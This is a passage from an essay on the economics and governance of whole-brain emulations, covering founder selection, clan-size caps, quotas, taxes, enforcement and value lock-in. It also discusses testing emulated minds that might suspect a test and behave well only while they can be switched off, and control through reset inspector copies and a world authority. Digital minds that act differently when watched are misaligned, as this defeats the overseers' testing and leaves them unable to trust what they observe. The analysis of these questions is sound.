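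Shulman and Bostrom discuss this power of numbers in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, beginning with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human one, but a very large population can have the same effect. Copying software would make such populations possible, and adding up well-being could then favour almost any way of life that was cheap to run and slightly enjoyable.

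Schwitzgebel accepts that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, would probably approve of a world full of delighted AI servants, and he doesn't expect to persuade them otherwise. Since thoughtful people disagree about ethics, Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that creators of AI avoid doing anything that would be heinous under any reasonable ethical theory with many informed supporters. Applied to ems, this would rule out creating miserable workers, which utilitarians would condemn, or cheerful slaves, which believers in individual rights would. It probably wouldn't rule out creating a free and happy population that lacked variety, because few theories treat that as heinous.

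Schwitzgebel and Garza think such caution is reasonable partly because nobody has to create human-grade AI, and holding back is unlikely to cause anything terrible. But a single employer who held back in a competitive em economy could go bankrupt, so such caution would work only if employers or governments could agree on it.

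## Whether the choice of founders and the rules of copying could change the outcome

Writers on emulation have proposed several ways to change which people employers copy. The least demanding requires only that the first laboratory to succeed choose its founders well. Others need governments to limit copying or give emulations rights, and Bostrom's needs an authority over the whole world.

### Choosing early emulations for their character

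Shulman ended his paper on superorganisms by suggesting that people shape early emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He thought the self-sacrificing groups he forecast might build a world authority. If the first emulations were kind, whatever developed from them might stay closer to human values.

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, described how the testing might work. Researchers could restart the same emulated person repeatedly from the same point, see how she behaves, and give her a carefully defined role. Salamon wanted such people to develop designed AI more cautiously than humans in an arms race would. A head start would give them more time to do so. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country, and emulations running at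 1,000 times human speed would experience a similar lead as 4,000 years.

Speed would also allow much longer tests than any employer can give today. In about five weeks, testers could watch a candidate hold a simulated high office for a century. But Hanson expects ems in unusual situations to suspect a test, and if the candidate did, her good behaviour would reveal little about what she would do once nobody could switch her off. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might stop people from using emulations this way.

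At first, only the leading laboratory has to agree to these measures. The difficulty comes when a rival scans its own founders. On the earlier figures, an employer who insists on a quality found in one person in a thousand gets founders who produce about 14% less than the best available. Kind founders could withstand that shortfall while they had no competitors. Once they had competitors, they would depend on their head start, which would protect them best if scanning stayed expensive. If scanning became cheap, they would probably need legal protection.

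### What a cap on clan size would achieve

If the law limited each clan to 0.1% of all copies, there would have to be at least 1,000 clans, and the effective number of founders couldn't fall below 1,000 either. This would prevent the kind of accident described earlier, in which one clan with 30% of the copies decides what most ems believe.

But employers would fill the 1,000 places with the 1,000 most productive people they could get. If 20 equal clans would otherwise have done all the work, the cap would lower the founders' average productivity from about 6.0 to 5.3 standard deviations above the human mean. Their average on a trait that correlates at 0.2 with productivity would fall only from 1.2 to 1.1. Even with a cap 10,000 times stricter, which would require ten million clans, the founders' average on that trait would be about 0.7 standard deviations above the human mean.

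Legislators would also have to decide what a cap should measure. A cap on a clan's share of computing power would be harder to evade than a cap on its number of copies, because an em running at 1,000 times human speed does roughly as much work as 1,000 ems running at human speed. A clan could hold most of the judgeships while staying below 0.1% of the population, unless the cap also applied within occupations.

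### Lotteries and quotas

A government could choose founders by lottery so that they resemble humanity. Their average on every trait would then be close to the human average. But if each standard deviation of productivity adds a fifth of average output, as in the earlier examples, randomly chosen founders would produce about 52% less than the most productive thousand. A lottery among volunteers would also represent only volunteers, who would be an unusual group if the scan were fatal.

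Quotas can reduce output far less. A government could divide humanity into 1,000 groups of eight million people by nation or religion, and let employers copy the most productive member of each. If the groups were about equally productive, this would lower output by less than 1%, because the best of eight million people is nearly as exceptional as a typical member of the best thousand overall. It would include many of the peoples and faiths that selection might otherwise miss. A quota could also balance the sexes. Hanson expected that uploads might include far more men than women, since men now dominate the very top of the fields that employers would probably reward.

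Employers would still choose the most driven worker from each group, though, so the founders would be as unusual in temperament as before. To correct that, the government would need quotas for conscientiousness itself. It could rank humanity by conscientiousness, divide the ranking into 1,000 equal groups, and again let employers take the best worker from each. If the correlation between conscientiousness and productivity is 0.2, the loss is about 2%, because there are superb workers at every level of conscientiousness. If the correlation is 0.5, the loss is about 8%.

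Making founders representative in a few chosen respects might be cheap, but making them representative in every respect would be very expensive. The cheaper approach corrects only for traits that the law lists and someone can measure. Candidates who wanted to be founders might also lie on the personality tests.

The size of the loss matters because countries compete. The table is based on the assumptions that two economies start out equal, the unregulated one doubles every three weeks, and a regulated economy's growth slows in proportion to its lost output.

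| Rule | Output lost | Size of the unregulated rival after 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Best worker from each of 1,000 equal groups | Under 1% | 1.04 times as large |
| Founders matched to humanity on one trait | 2% | 1.1 times |
| Cap of 0.1% per clan, where 20 equal clans would otherwise do the work | 6% | 1.4 times |
| Lottery | 52% | More than 17 times |

A country could probably keep a cheap quota for the year or two that Hanson expects the em era to last, but it could keep a lottery for long only if its rivals did too. Free trade would make even the cheap rules harder to maintain, because foreign ems with a small advantage could take over large, standardised occupations, as worker A displaced worker B.

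### Hanson and Hughes on enforcing a limit

In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes called the future in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) reproduces the email debate that followed, much of it about whether Hanson had recommended this future or only predicted it. Hanson said economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest to analyse, and that he remained open to regulation. Hughes eventually accepted that the essay was meant as a forecast, but still doubted it was free of value judgments.

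Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about what regulation could do. Hughes wanted governments to slow the transition, redistribute income and limit how fast uploads could multiply. He also proposed a maximum working week of 50 hours and a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal. Hanson replied that to keep wages far above the cost of hardware, governments would have to prevent the vast majority of possible uploads from existing. To stop selection, he argued, they would also have to severely restrict how many copies anyone could make of each individual.

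Hanson used the example of an upload called John Smith to show why employers would be tempted to evade a wage law. In the example, hardware costs $1 a year per worker, but the legal wage is $100. John wants to start a business with 10,000 employees, which would cost him $1 million a year if he paid the legal wage. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies wouldn't report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer capable of running an upload efficiently, or work out how many people each product should take to make. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times the unregulated level.

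This argument is much stronger against high minimum wages than against a cap on each clan's share of jobs. If the law limits only that share, people from other clans can fill the jobs, and wages stay close to the cost of hardware. John could still save money by using hidden copies of himself, but only as much as his advantage over the next-best legal worker, perhaps a few percent, which might not cover the cost of hiding them. Enforcers of the cap would mostly have to worry about people who want more copies of themselves for reasons other than money.

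Hughes thought enforcement would get cheaper. He said he drove above the speed limit every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everybody would take too many police officers. Automatic detection could change that, and voters could then decide whether they wanted to keep the law. Hanson's book later described a similar method, in which a short-lived copy of a police officer examines private information and reports only violations of the law. Such inspectors could search for hidden ems without revealing an owner's other secrets, but only in machines that the authorities know about.

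No national inspector could search a computer in another country. Hanson said that governments would have to prevent "free wage zones" anywhere in the world, which would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

A moral disagreement lay behind the practical one. Hughes argued that only existing people have rights, so a limit on new uploads wrongs nobody. Hanson thought that creating someone with a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives is a serious objection to a limit, though not necessarily a decisive one. This is another reason to distinguish a cap on total population, which prevents lives, from a cap on each clan, which mostly changes who is created.

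In a comment on the debate, the novelist David Brin considered taxing rapid copying to encourage uploads to invest more in fewer descendants. A flat tax on each copy wouldn't stop the best workers from displacing the rest. If the tax doubled the cost of running an em, prices would rise until worker A could just cover that cost, and B would still fall about 5% short. To prevent that, the tax rate would have to rise with the size of the clan.

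### Which rights would alter selection

A right that emulations can waive, such as a right to rest, may do little to change who gets the jobs, because employers will prefer those who waive it. Hughes proposed a stricter rule that would require uploads to spend at least 30% of their processing time on unpaid personal enrichment. Nobody could then outcompete others by giving up leisure altogether, although those whose hobbies improved their work would have an advantage. If the leisure added nothing to output, a rival country without the rule would be about five times as large after 24 weeks, under the table's assumptions.

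Other rights would not work without limits on copying. Bostrom points out that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads reproduce freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. If every upload had an equal vote, a clan could also win an election by making more copies. Hughes suggests a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. A clan with 30% of all copies would have 30% of the votes in the chamber for bodies, but no more than any other clan in the chamber for personalities.

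The same question about who counts complicates redistribution. Hanson pointed out that each member of a large clan might own almost nothing while the clan was rich. Taxing copies to support humans who had lost their jobs would then take money from individuals poorer than the recipients. Hughes favoured transfers from rich to poor in general, but admitted he didn't know how to treat clans.

### Changing which traits pay

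Bostrom proposes changing which kinds of life are profitable by taxing practices that remove what people value, such as outsourcing most of one's mind, and subsidising emulations who keep wider interests. He argues that this is better than a ban because people could still use outsourcing where it was most productive.

In the earlier example, an em who spent a tenth of its running time on leisure produced 90 units, while a rival who never rested produced 100. A 10% tax on the rival's output would make the two equally profitable, and a higher tax would make employers prefer the em with leisure. But the tax authority would have to distinguish leisure from time that only looks like leisure. If playing music reduced an employer's tax bill, competition would favour ems who played at the least expense to the employer, whether or not they enjoyed it.

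People who valued such lives could also pay for them privately, but Bostrom doubts that enough of them would. A million people might want music and friendship to survive into the distant future, yet each would spend her money on something else because her own contribution would make almost no difference.

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep up the policy of taxing drudgery, because it has no outside competitors. If one country taxed drudgery and others didn't, selection would continue between countries instead of between workers. The country with the tax might even abandon it before losing any ground, because it could foresee the loss. Bostrom says a singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a moral code with provisions for its own enforcement.

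Shulman describes how countries that don't trust one another might build such an alliance. Each would contribute copies of its officials to joint inspection teams. The teams would work inside software that everyone could examine, send only short public messages, and be regularly reset to saved states so they couldn't carry secrets home. Any member could raise the alarm independently. A country could then admit foreign inspectors without giving them information useful for an attack.

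Some parties might still refuse to join an agreement to limit competition. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that writers on competition often treat as one. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off, as in an arms race, and all the parties would welcome an agreement they could trust. Clans that give up leisure only because their rivals do are in this position. In the second, some competitors may want what the others regard as waste. Carlsmith's extreme case is an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would have no reason to accept a limit on growth.

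A founder who wanted as many copies of herself as possible would be a mild human version of this. Bostrom assumes such people already exist. Most clans could therefore join a treaty voluntarily, but some would have to be restrained by force.

Carlsmith also examines the more hopeful strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can do whatever their rivals do to gain resources and then spend those resources differently. For example, a founder who loves music could work without rest for years and go to concerts afterwards. The assumption fails if she objects to the winning method itself, such as making and deleting copies who suffer. Ems on near-subsistence wages would also benefit little from this strategy, because they would never have much to spend.

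### How long a founding choice would last

Suppose kind clans start with 99% of all hardware and everyone reinvests what they earn. The kind clans double in size every three weeks, and the others grow 5% faster. The others would need between seven and eight years to catch up, which is longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. If deleting copies freely let the others grow three times as fast as the kind clans, they would catch up in about ten weeks.

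These figures apply only to clans that own their hardware. A kind clan that lived on wages could be displaced as quickly as worker B. Giving the first founders property might therefore preserve their values longer than choosing slightly better founders would.

Employers would also have to choose founders again as ems aged. Hanson allows an em a few subjective centuries before retirement, which would pass in a few months at 1,000 times human speed. Employers could then restart the same founders from earlier saved states and retrain them, which would preserve their original values but not necessarily the values they had after training. They could instead scan younger people, as Hanson expects. A rule about founders would have to cover each new group, or it would gradually lose its effect.

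Resetting copies to a saved state would preserve values much more reliably. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He argues that the regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics.

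Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and software deteriorates even though it doesn't age biologically. MacAskill partly answers this in his later essay, arguing that past rulers lost control because they died, couldn't determine their successors' values, or faced new technologies and foreign enemies. He argues that a world power that could copy its officials, and had already discovered nearly all useful technology, would have few of these problems.

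Hanson's objection still matters while technology is changing quickly. Resetting an em discards what it has learned, which would be a small loss for guards, who do much the same work every day, but a large one for engineers. In an em society, the values of the police might therefore stay fixed while those of the workforce changed.

Copies that kept a founder's kindness would also keep her mistakes. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without their elders' fixed opinions. If so, a society that kept restarting its best people from saved states could lose one of the main ways people have corrected such mistakes.

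### The case against control

An authority strong enough to stop selection could also impose its own values. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and the copied officials that Shulman described could help it do so.

Hanson argues that control is a greater danger than competition. He was responding to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which recommends a long period of debate about what is good, protected by limits on competition between cultures. Hanson agrees that competition might eventually make values converge, but guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations could regulate competition. He suspects that many people support such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

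Whether he is right depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose a well-run singleton would produce a future worth 100, competition one worth 40, and tyranny one worth 0. Creating the singleton then has the higher expected value if the chance of tyranny is below 60%. If competition were worth 80, the chance of tyranny would have to be below 20%. If competition were worth 40 but tyranny were worth −100, the limit would be 30%.

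Carlsmith thinks that even a world of pure competition might keep consciousness, and perhaps cooperation, if capable minds need them. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require people to constrain competition a good deal. But he warns that people who call for control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get stagnation or full totalitarianism instead.

Some proposals carry more of this risk than others. A tax that rewards good lives would require someone to decide which values are best, while an agreement to cap each clan's share would need inspectors but not that judgment. Governments could also keep the scans of people whom employers stopped copying, so that a later generation could bring them back.

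Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. For example, a copying law could expire unless the clans renewed it. The term would have to be very short by human standards, since a one-month law would bind an em running at 1,000 times human speed for more than 80 subjective years.
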